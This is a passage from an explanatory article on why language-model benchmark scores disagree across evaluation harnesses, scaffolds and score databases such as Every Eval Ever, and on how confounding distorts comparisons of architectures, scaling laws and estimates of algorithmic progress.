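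A team that trained an exact copy of LLaMA 65B and tested it with the early harness would have measured 48.8%, compared that with Meta's 63% and concluded that its training had failed. Some failed reproductions may be due to this kind of difference between harnesses.

Hugging Face did not think any of the three rules was clearly the best. Comparing only the four letters gives models credit for answers they would not have written, which may help weak models too much. This method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models don't always provide. Volunteers soon changed the LM Evaluation Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began testing every model again. An MMLU score from the LM Evaluation Harness therefore depends on which version was used.

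### One loss, two perplexities

Scores can differ even when the model's outputs are identical. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of its average loss. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, compare two ways of taking the average on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. If L is the loss summed over the whole text, then

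perplexity per token = exp(L / number of tokens),

perplexity per word = exp(L / number of words).

For Llama-2-7B, a later Meta model, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second gives 8.79, with the same L in both. The natural logarithms of these scores are 1.70 per token and 2.17 per word, so the tokenizer must split the text into about 2.17/1.70 = 1.28 tokens per word.

OPT-6.7B, an older model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which implies only 1.05 tokens per word. Llama-2's loss is spread over more tokens, which lowers its perplexity per token. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama-2's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word. Perplexity per word is the fairer comparison because both models predict the same words.

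Researchers often use perplexity to measure how much compression has degraded a model. The scripts released with GPTQ and SpinQuant, two compression methods, report perplexity per token, while the LM Evaluation Harness reports it per word and per byte. If someone compressed Llama-2-7B without degrading it, measured 8.79 with the harness and compared that with the published 5.47, they would wrongly conclude that compression had made the model much worse.

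### The software around an agent

Many newer benchmarks give a model a task to carry out with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A program called a scaffold supplies the tools, returns their results to the model and controls when the run ends. Batzner and colleagues collected scores for two Claude models on the hard version of CORE-Bench, the benchmark in which agents rerun published code.

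| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2%, at a cost of $332 | 77.8%, at a cost of $87 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1%, at a cost of $412 | 42.2%, at a cost of $169 |

The newer model scores 35.6 points higher with Claude Code but 8.9 points lower with CORE-Agent, though some of that smaller gap may be chance. A database that stored only the model, the benchmark and the score would contain contradictory evidence about which model is better at this work.

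The scaffold can also change the cost without changing the score. On CocoaBench, another test of agents, GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% with both Codex and OpenClaw, but the full test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw.

### Papers with Code

Databases of published scores also contain these differences. For years the best-known was Papers with Code, which, according to Coursera, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched in 2018. The site linked papers to their code and datasets and kept a leaderboard for each benchmark. Authors could submit their results, other people could submit results for them, and a program extracted tables from papers on the preprint server arXiv.

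A copy of the site's entry for LLaMA 65B survives on the *LLaMA-65B* page of CodeSOTA, a competing website. The entry gives an MMLU accuracy of 63.4%, a rank and a link to Meta's paper, but doesn't identify the harness. A user who also saw 48.8% on Hugging Face's leaderboard could not have learned from the entry why the scores differed.

Facebook, now Meta, bought Papers with Code in December 2019. According to López-Moreno and colleagues, the company promised to keep the site a "neutral, open and free resource". Meta closed the site on July 24, 2025. The next day Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it.

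López-Moreno and colleagues write that the closure of Papers with Code destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old benchmark tables and links to code written by people other than a paper's authors. Much of the data survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which has five datasets, including the benchmark tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Hugging Face dates the files to the end of July. Nobody corrects the archived scores or adds new ones, and CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* says that programs can no longer query the site as they used to.

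Hugging Face's own system covers less than Papers with Code did. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Papers with Code accepted results reported anywhere, while Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its site and to work with its testing software. In February 2026, Hugging Face added Community Evals (InfoQ, *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*, 2026). A benchmark's owner publishes a file specifying how to run the test, and the site gathers the scores that people post with their models and keeps a history of every change. A shared specification should reduce the differences between harnesses, but the scores still come from whoever chooses to post them.

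In 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face began to rebuild Papers with Code, using AI agents to read papers and generate the leaderboards. At first he checked the agents' results himself, and he started with influential papers already known to have leading scores. Choosing such papers is a sensible way to help people find the best method, but the database will contain few ordinary results.

A database that extracts scores automatically can still mix results from different harnesses. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) presents a leaderboard for models that learn from graphs, compiled by a program that reads the source files of papers on arXiv, which has about 80% of the papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML between 2022 and 2024. Its creators warn that the program may merge results obtained under different test procedures, and that even people find it hard to judge whether two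 results are compatible. They accept only results that use the same metric, look for outliers and remove some entries by hand.

Their collection does reveal weak baselines. On the Cornell dataset, they compared each paper's results with the best score that any paper had reported for a multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network that ignores the links in the graph. That score beat every more specialised method in 57.3% of the papers with results on Cornell. Part of this comes from the best-of-k effect, and a few of the scores may come from an easier test procedure. The best perceptron score may also be newer than some of the papers compared with it.

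### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face avoided mixing harnesses on the Open LLM Leaderboard by running every test itself. From 2023, people could submit models with public weights, and Hugging Face ran them through the LM Evaluation Harness on spare capacity in its cluster. It published the results as a dataset. By mid-2024 it had tested more than 7,500 models, and the site had received over 2 million visitors, according to Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering.

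Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that models had reached the human baseline on several of the first set of benchmarks, including MMLU, and that some newer models showed signs of having trained on the test questions. In June 2024 the company therefore switched to six harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a more difficult version of MMLU) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

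Using one harness makes scores comparable, but its scoring rules still affect which model scores highest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that at least four of the six benchmarks generally gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions. One that guesses the rest will score 70% on average, while one that answers "I don't know" will score 60%.

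For months, the leaderboard's scoring program also marked as wrong some correct answers that had an unexpected format. The answers were to MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face evaluated 3,751 submissions again in February 2025. The average MATH-Hard score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face could make this correction because it had run every test with the same program. The operators of a site that copies scores from papers would have had to ask each research team to correct its own scores.

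Hugging Face stopped accepting submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard on March 13, 2025. By then the second version had results for 4,576 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page puts the total since 2023 at over 11,000. The creators said the benchmarks had become obsolete because models were improving mainly at reasoning and working as agents, which the six tests did not cover.

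The day after the closure, burtenshaw, who works at Hugging Face, recommended a list of leaderboards run by other groups and argued that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. One user replied that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them with other models.

### Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever accepts benchmark scores from any source and runs no tests itself. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. Contributors describe each score in a common format, or schema, which the organisers developed with comments from about 150 researchers. Each record is a file describing one evaluation run of one model.

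| Part of the record | What contributors enter | Why users need it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they developed the model, and whether the score comes from a log or a published page | Developers have a stake in the result |
| Model | Its name, and the company or local software that ran it | The same weights can give different answers on different systems |
| Settings | For example, the temperature and the limit on output length | They can change the score |
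| Results | Each score, its metric and its uncertainty, and whether lower is better | A score of 0.31 is good on some tests of toxic language and bad on most tests of coding |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each prompt, output and mark | Users can recalculate the score |

Contributors also name the harness and its version. Those who have the original logs rarely have to fill in a record by hand, because the project provides converters for HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Volunteers have written others for public leaderboards, including the Open LLM Leaderboard and SWE-bench Verified. The converter for the LM Evaluation Harness stores perplexity per word and per byte as separate metrics, so that nobody averages them by accident. Another program checks that each record follows the schema.

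Batzner and colleagues decided to accept incomplete records. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results.

The maintainers also keep conflicting scores. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, are valid records, each labelled with its harness. If somebody submitted a third score without naming the harness, the checking program would give a warning but accept the score, with the missing harness marked. The maintainers do not decide which of two sound measurements is right, and they do not edit records. To correct a mistake, they add a new record, link it to the old one and keep both. They mark a withdrawn record as retracted but do not delete it, so people can still repeat any analysis that used it.

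If an agent's developers objected that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the old score as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new one. No contributor had yet raised such a dispute when Batzner and colleagues described this procedure.

This policy preserves evidence that an editor might have thrown away, but it also lets in duplicates. A baseline score that one team measured and ten later papers quoted could enter the database eleven times. The checking program warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them, so users have to remove them before calculating an average.

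### What the records contain

By May 4, 2026, Every Eval Ever had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing papers. Another 12%, or 27,444 results, came from Hugging Face. Nearly all of these must be from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, since its 4,576 models and six benchmarks would give 27,456 results.

The number of distinct models is smaller than 22,235, because some appear under more than one name. The list of the 25 most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Their combined 1,214 results would rank second, just ahead of GPT-4 with 1,211. The list also includes "Human", which covers the scores of people who took the tests.

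Most records lack the details that would explain a difference between two scores. The table shows how often contributors supplied some of these details, averaged over the 31 formats in which results arrived.

| Detail | Share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
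| Inference platform, meaning the service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of the output | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

These averages give each format the same weight, however few results it has. The inference platform is missing or unknown for 98% of individual results. Some of these gaps are harmless, because the schema has a separate field for people who ran a model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did for its leaderboard. But most of the results come from papers, which rarely give the information for either field. A user can usually find out who published a score in the database but not how they obtained it.

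Coverage is best for tests of a single model on text. The schema only partly supports image tests, multi-agent systems and ratings by human voters, such as Arena's. Batzner and colleagues also expect errors and uneven coverage, because the database relies on voluntary contributions.

They estimate that running all these tests again would cost between about $4,000 and $368,000. They assume 230,000 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 1,000 questions that use 100 tokens of input and 20 of output. With a very cheap model, each combination would cost 1.8 cents, or about $4,000 in total. The other two estimates include a second model that grades the answers, which adds 60% to the number of tokens. Each combination would then cost $0.96 with a mid-priced model, or about $221,000 in total, and $1.60 with an expensive one, or about $368,000.

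The true cost is probably much higher, because these figures leave out agents, reasoning and repeated runs. Running a single system on CocoaBench cost between $111 and $342, about 70 to 210 times the highest of the three estimates for one combination. The database saves this money only for people who can use a score as it stands. Someone whose comparison depends on a temperature that nobody recorded still has to run the test.

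Records that include individual answers are more useful. Batzner and colleagues used them to estimate how hard each question is with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one point higher. The values of θ and b are those that best fit the graded answers.

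They applied this to GPQA, Wordle Arena (a word-guessing game) and JudgeBench (which tests how well models grade other models' answers). The Wordle Arena questions appeared the hardest and the most varied, a comparison that average scores could not have supported. The comparison is still tentative, because they analysed each benchmark separately and a different number of models was tested on each, so the three difficulty scales may not match.

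### Organisations that run the tests themselves

Model developers seldom publish scores that allow a direct comparison. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025 and found that the release announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Someone usually has to run the same test on models from different companies to compare them.

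Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave nearly all the major models the same prompts and the same five examples for each subject, and made each model write out the letter of its answer. The researchers published every prompt and prediction and compared their scores with the developers' own. The files, including the specification of each run, are in a public directory at Stanford (2024). Treating every model alike is still hard. The researchers had to use a different prompt for Claude, and even a shared prompt may suit some models better than others.

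Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and publishes a general index of model ability. Its table lists each model's exact version and how much the model could reason before answering. For example, the August 5, 2025 version of Claude Opus 4.1, with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, scores 144.3 (range 141.7 to 150.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.9 (range 144.2 to 152.6). The ranges overlap too much to show which model is better. A typical paper would report neither the range nor the reasoning limit.

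Arena also collects its own data, from users' votes, and publishes the full history of its leaderboard. Companies' private testing of variants affects these ratings, but the same procedure produces all of them.

Running the tests centrally costs money and limits how many can be run. Users also depend on the organisation's choice of benchmarks and its willingness to keep running them, as the end of the Open LLM Leaderboard showed.

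### Rerunning HELM

Even HELM's carefully documented results are not always repeatable. Batzner and colleagues ran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 of its benchmarks. They converted HELM's official results and their own to the Every Eval Ever format and compared the scores for each question. They matched questions by a hash of the prompt text and the correct answer, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

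The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, a task of deciding whether two product listings describe the same item. HELM builds a table of possible pairs and uses a fixed seed to pick 1,000 of them by their position in the table. A newer version of pandas, a common data library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. The official and new runs numbered their questions the same way, so all 1,000 numbers matched even though none of the questions were the same. Anyone who had matched the results by number would have compared answers to different questions. Batzner and colleagues recovered the official questions by using the older software.

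The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a test of reasoning with synthetic facts. The official answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and earned some marks. HELM had told the model to stop at the first line break. On the online service that apparently ran the official test, every answer began with a line break, so HELM removed the whole answer before scoring it.

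On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for all three models. HELM runs this test at temperature 1, so the model picks its tokens at random and some disagreement is normal. If each answer has probability p of being correct, two independent runs give the same score with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 92% when p is 4.2% for every question. If some questions are easier than others, agreement is higher for the same average p, because both runs tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the official files hold one answer per question and the new ones hold five.

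Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, where the model really had given different answers. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that ran the model caused this, but they could not separate its effect from differences in numerical precision, the tokenizer or the copy of the weights. They needed HELM's own files and source code to explain the empty answers, because the records in Every Eval Ever did not identify the service. Scores copied from papers usually have no such files.

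## What the databases can and cannot show about architectures and datasets

People who compare two architectures in a database of contributed runs can pick the wrong one even if the records are complete, because the runs may differ in more than architecture.

### What goes into a score

One way to see the problem is to write the score of a single run as a sum:

score = average + architecture + dataset + compute + tuning + date + (architecture × dataset) + noise.

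Each term after the average is a positive or negative number of points. The date term covers any unrecorded changes over time, such as better training data. The product in brackets is an interaction, which is the amount an architecture gains or loses on a particular dataset beyond what its average strength and the dataset's difficulty would predict.

Two of these terms are confounded when they always change together. If every run of architecture A used twice as much compute as every run of B, the data can't show how much of the gap between A and B comes from architecture and how much from compute. Adding more runs of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the gap but doesn't help separate the two effects. The table compares the two kinds of database.

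| Term | Planned grid | Contributed database |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Every architecture runs on the same datasets | Varies with dataset, tuning and the people who ran it |
| Dataset | Clear, if the grid has several | Clear only where people ran the same architectures on several datasets |
| Compute | The team fixes it or varies it on purpose | Tends to be larger in newer runs |
| Tuning | The same for all, which may suit some architectures better | Usually unrecorded |
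| Date | Nearly the same for all runs | Varies with compute and architecture |
| Architecture × dataset | Clear, if the team repeats runs | Hard to tell from unrecorded differences |
| Noise | The spread between repeated runs | Apparent repeats may differ in unrecorded settings |

Few databases can separate the effects of architecture, dataset, their interaction and random variation between runs. NAS-Bench-101 repeats its runs but has only one dataset, so it can't show whether the effect of an architecture depends on the dataset. LCBench has 35 datasets but only one run of each configuration per dataset, so its data can't distinguish an interaction from noise.

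### When the pooled average picks the wrong winner

In an invented example, a database holds 100 runs of architecture A and 100 of B on two datasets.

| Architecture | Easy dataset | Hard dataset | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (20 runs) | 60 (80 runs) | 66 |
| B | 88 (80 runs) | 58 (20 runs) | 82 |

Architecture A scores two points higher than architecture B on both datasets, but B's pooled average is 16 points higher than A's. Both architectures score 30 points more on the easy dataset than on the other, and the easy dataset accounts for 80% of B's runs but only 20% of A's. This difference in mix gives B an advantage of 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, and subtracting its two-point disadvantage leaves 16. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

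Weighting the datasets equally corrects the comparison, giving A 75 and B 73. Any other weights would also put A two points ahead, as long as they are the same for both architectures. This is true only because the example has no interaction, meaning that A's lead is the same on both datasets. If B scored 63 on the hard dataset instead of 58, A would lead by two points on the easy dataset and trail by three on the hard one. If a share w of the work were easy, A's overall lead would be 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3, so A would be the better choice only if more than 60% of the work were easy. The right value of w depends on what the user wants to do.

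A correction also requires that people ran A and B on some of the same datasets. If they had run A only on the hard dataset and B only on the easy one, the database would contain only two averages, 60 and 88. No calculation on those averages could show whether B is 28 points better and the datasets are equally hard, or A is two points better and B's dataset is 30 points easier.

### Whether an architecture change helps elsewhere

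Nearly all large language models are Transformers. Researchers have proposed many modifications to the architecture, each with experiments showing a gain. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google. It compared each with a 223-million-parameter baseline with the same hyperparameters on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

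Most of the modifications gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that researchers had invented in the same codebase. The codebase's importance is a reason for caution with contributed databases, because an inventor's results combine the effects of the architecture and the software around it. Mistakes in reimplementing the methods probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

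Some modifications also had different effects on different tasks. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections across layers, scored 26.80 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.62 for the baseline. On a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 54.3 compared with the baseline's 71.7, a drop that a database with only the translation runs would not have shown.

Narang and colleagues considered whether using the same hyperparameters for every architecture was unfair. They tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. This is only one case, and Wen and colleagues' work on optimizers shows that shared settings can seriously handicap a good method. A test with fixed hyperparameters shows whether a change helps people who add it to an existing recipe,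 but it is weaker evidence of the best performance the change could reach.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the comparison at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. All models trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, and its standard deviation across three baseline runs was 0.21 points.

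Of the 19 modifications, six were better than the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by more than two, and seven were within two standard deviations of it. With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, two improvements and five harmful changes remained significant. They then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the change from the baseline in points of accuracy.

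| Modification | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| AttnRes | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid Attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

Softpick and HybridNorm were the two significant improvements. Softpick subtracts a small constant from the attention weights and sets negative results to zero. HybridNorm changes where the model rescales its internal values. It failed at the larger size with all three seeds that Zhao and colleagues tried.

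All seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline of the same size. Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven look better. But if the noise is about as large as at 1.2 billion parameters, bad luck would explain only a few tenths of a point, and the smallest gain was 0.93. Their order at 1.2 billion parameters did not hold at 3 billion. The rank correlation was −0.27, though seven single runs are too few to estimate it well.

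The evidence for Softpick is good but not conclusive. A comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19, the number of modifications tested. However, the team ran Softpick two more times after seeing its first result, and both of those runs beat every baseline run.

Some failures may also be specific to the reimplementation. A method called HyperConnections made the smaller model worse and the larger one unstable, but its inventors had reported gains in a much larger model, with a component that the shared codebase could not support.

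Zhao and colleagues' results also show why a database should record more than the loss. Sigmoid Attention's validation loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower. Ranking the stored runs by loss would have placed it near the baseline.

### Whether rankings carry over to other datasets

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public language models on eight benchmarks, from general knowledge to programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted averages of the benchmarks that capture most of the variation between models. One average, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three together captured about 97%. They also cite an earlier study that found a strong correlation between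 question-answering benchmarks.

These results suggest that a model far ahead on one benchmark will usually be ahead on another, but they are much weaker evidence about models that are close together. In an invented example, each score is the sum of a general ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and a part specific to the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 100/104, or 0.96. If two models differ by one point in ability, the difference between their scores on a new benchmark has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.83, so the weaker model scores higher 36% of the time.

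Published improvements are usually small, so a new architecture and its baseline are more like this close pair than like a large model and a small one. Ruan and colleagues' 77 models ranged widely in size and training compute, which raises the correlation between benchmarks. Rankings of closely matched models can change even within one dataset, as Tsay and colleagues found when they divided the rows differently. They also cite a 2010 study in which common ways of testing classifiers often gave results significantly different from those of 500 repetitions of the test.

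### Scaling laws from public models

Developers use scaling laws to predict how well a large model will perform from the results of smaller ones. The usual form comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data are. Researchers choose the five constants E, A, B, α and β to fit the losses of models that already exist.

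In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) assembled losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families, where models in the same family differ only in size and amount of training. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, usually to the smaller models in a family, and used them to predict the loss of the largest ones. The best predictions were typically wrong by about 4%, which is close to the largest difference that other researchers had reported between random seeds. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

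The scaling-law constants differed greatly between model families. Choshen and colleagues could sometimes reuse the constants for model size from another family, and then needed only one new model. For OLMo, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. For OPT, a Meta family, their error for the 175-billion-parameter model was 37% starting from 8.7 billion parameters and 15% starting from 30 billion. They could not make one general recommendation for all the families because the published models covered different ranges of size.

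Confounding can also occur within a family. Many developers train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Since D = kN, model size and data then grow together. If α and β are equal, the law becomes

loss = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α,

and the runs determine only the combined quantity A + B/k^α. With α = 0.3 and k = 20, the pairs A = 10, B = 10 and A = 6, B = 19.8 both give about 14.1, so they fit equally well. At 100 tokens per parameter they give 12.5 and 11.0, which are different predictions.

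In practice α and β are close but not equal, so the problem is a matter of degree. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) derived a test of whether a set of runs covers enough ratios to separate A from B. Of 24 published sets, 13 failed, mostly by a small margin. The team then trained about 1,900 small models. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to runs that varied size and data independently of each other predicted held-out models better than fits to runs limited to fixed ratios.

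The collection of Choshen and colleagues includes 243 ratios of tokens to parameters, from under 1 to over 4,000. This variety is an advantage of pooling models that different people trained. They also fitted their scaling laws to intermediate checkpoints, which gives many ratios for a single model but assumes that a model stopped partway through a long run resembles one that finished a shorter run.

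Even with good coverage, several scaling laws may fit the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted a law to each of four published sets of runs by the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, these laws differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of this difference arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

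Such large factors are compatible with the small errors that Choshen and colleagues found, because the factors measure compute and the errors measure loss. Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 0.4 is above the floor E, and the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.15. Reducing the total loss by 4%, or 0.08, then takes (0.4/0.32)^(1/0.15), or about 4.4, times as much compute.

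Shared records would at least let other people check such fits. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) had to reconstruct the Chinchilla data from published plots. They found that confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published constants added another error. The corrected law agreed with DeepMind's two other methods.

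To avoid comparing compute between model families, Ruan and colleagues used ability on standard benchmarks to predict scores on harder tasks. Their laws, fitted to 47 weaker models, predicted the scores of 30 stronger models much better than laws based on compute did. This method works for deciding whether, for example, a prompting technique will still help stronger models. It can't show which architecture uses compute better, because each family's efficiency also depends on its data and tuning.

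### Algorithms or compute

The same confounding lies behind a dispute about how fast AI algorithms improve. Developers now need far less compute to reach a given level of performance than they did ten years ago. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the improvement from the results of hundreds of past models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites 2024 research that found the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

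Such an estimate counts whatever compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. But the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year over the same period, so compute and algorithms changed together over time. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten.

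Gundlach and colleagues ran a planned experiment, removing modern improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The improvements they tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network. This was less than the 21.7-fold product of the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100-fold.

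They attribute most of the missing gain to improvements that grow with scale. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^−p for an old method and C^−q for a new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. To match an old run with compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(p/q), so it saves a factor that grows as C^(1−p/q). If q is 25% larger than p, that factor grows as C^0.2, and a thousand times more compute makes it about four times as large. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

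Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result depends on the kind of long extrapolation that Mlodozeniec and Frei found unreliable. The experiments separate the causes of the gain only for small models, and the causes are confounded in the historical data that covers large ones.

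*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms mainly helped large models, but suggests that developers may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up compute. If so, the historical record doesn't show how many improvements for small models they would have found had compute stayed constant.

### Rising scores and used-up benchmarks

A benchmark's best score can rise because models improved, because there were more attempts, or because the training data contained test questions. It can level off because models stopped improving or because the benchmark can no longer measure the improvement. In the item response model from the previous section, one extra point of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%.

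Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the top models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher, they call the benchmark stagnated. They measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks with an index based on the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅:

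index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference.

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed saturation.

The number of saturated benchmarks depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions n with its square root. If the best of five models scores 95% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 93%, the formula treats the benchmark as if it had 100 questions. The standard error is then 3.4 points and the index is 0.70, which they class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.34 points and the index is practically zero. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks were in the same class under both calculations. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92,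 so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting saturated ones.

The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models that all score 40% would therefore produce a high value, even though the task is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a new kind of model, such as one that reasons before answering, can make such a benchmark useful again.

Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks were more often saturated. Whether the test questions were public seemed to make no difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts were less often saturated. Age may explain part of this result, because the groups compared by construction method also differed in age. Age itself combines several causes, since an older benchmark has been used to test more models and its questions have had more time to spread online.

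### Results that are missing or misleading

Runs that never reach a database also bias its results. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, both have a standard deviation of 0.26 points across runs, and people upload a comparison only if the new method wins. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.37 points. The average of the positive differences is 0.80 times that, or 0.29 points. Averaging a thousand uploads would therefore give a precise estimate of 0.29 points, although the true gain is zero. This effect adds to the best-of-k effect within each team.

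Missing fields cause trouble even when people upload all their results. Choshen and colleagues note that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model exists in two versions, because its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and that their losses differ by 40%. A record that omits the version could refer to either. Researchers sometimes drop incomplete records, but only about one record in fifty in Every Eval Ever has a known inference platform. Those records may come from unusually careful evaluators or from a few popular models. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies account for 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results.

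Test data in the training set is harder to detect because it raises one model's score on one benchmark. In the sum at the start of this section, this looks the same as an interaction between architecture and dataset. A researcher might conclude that an architecture suits mathematics when the model was trained on the test questions. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this. Testing the model on questions of similar difficulty, written after it finished training, would help to distinguish the two.

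### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to compare architectures only within groups of runs that share a dataset, evaluation harness and compute budget, then average the gaps across groups. In the example with A and B, this gives the correct gap of two points. It assumes that each group has runs of both architectures and that nothing else differs between those runs, including how carefully people tuned them.

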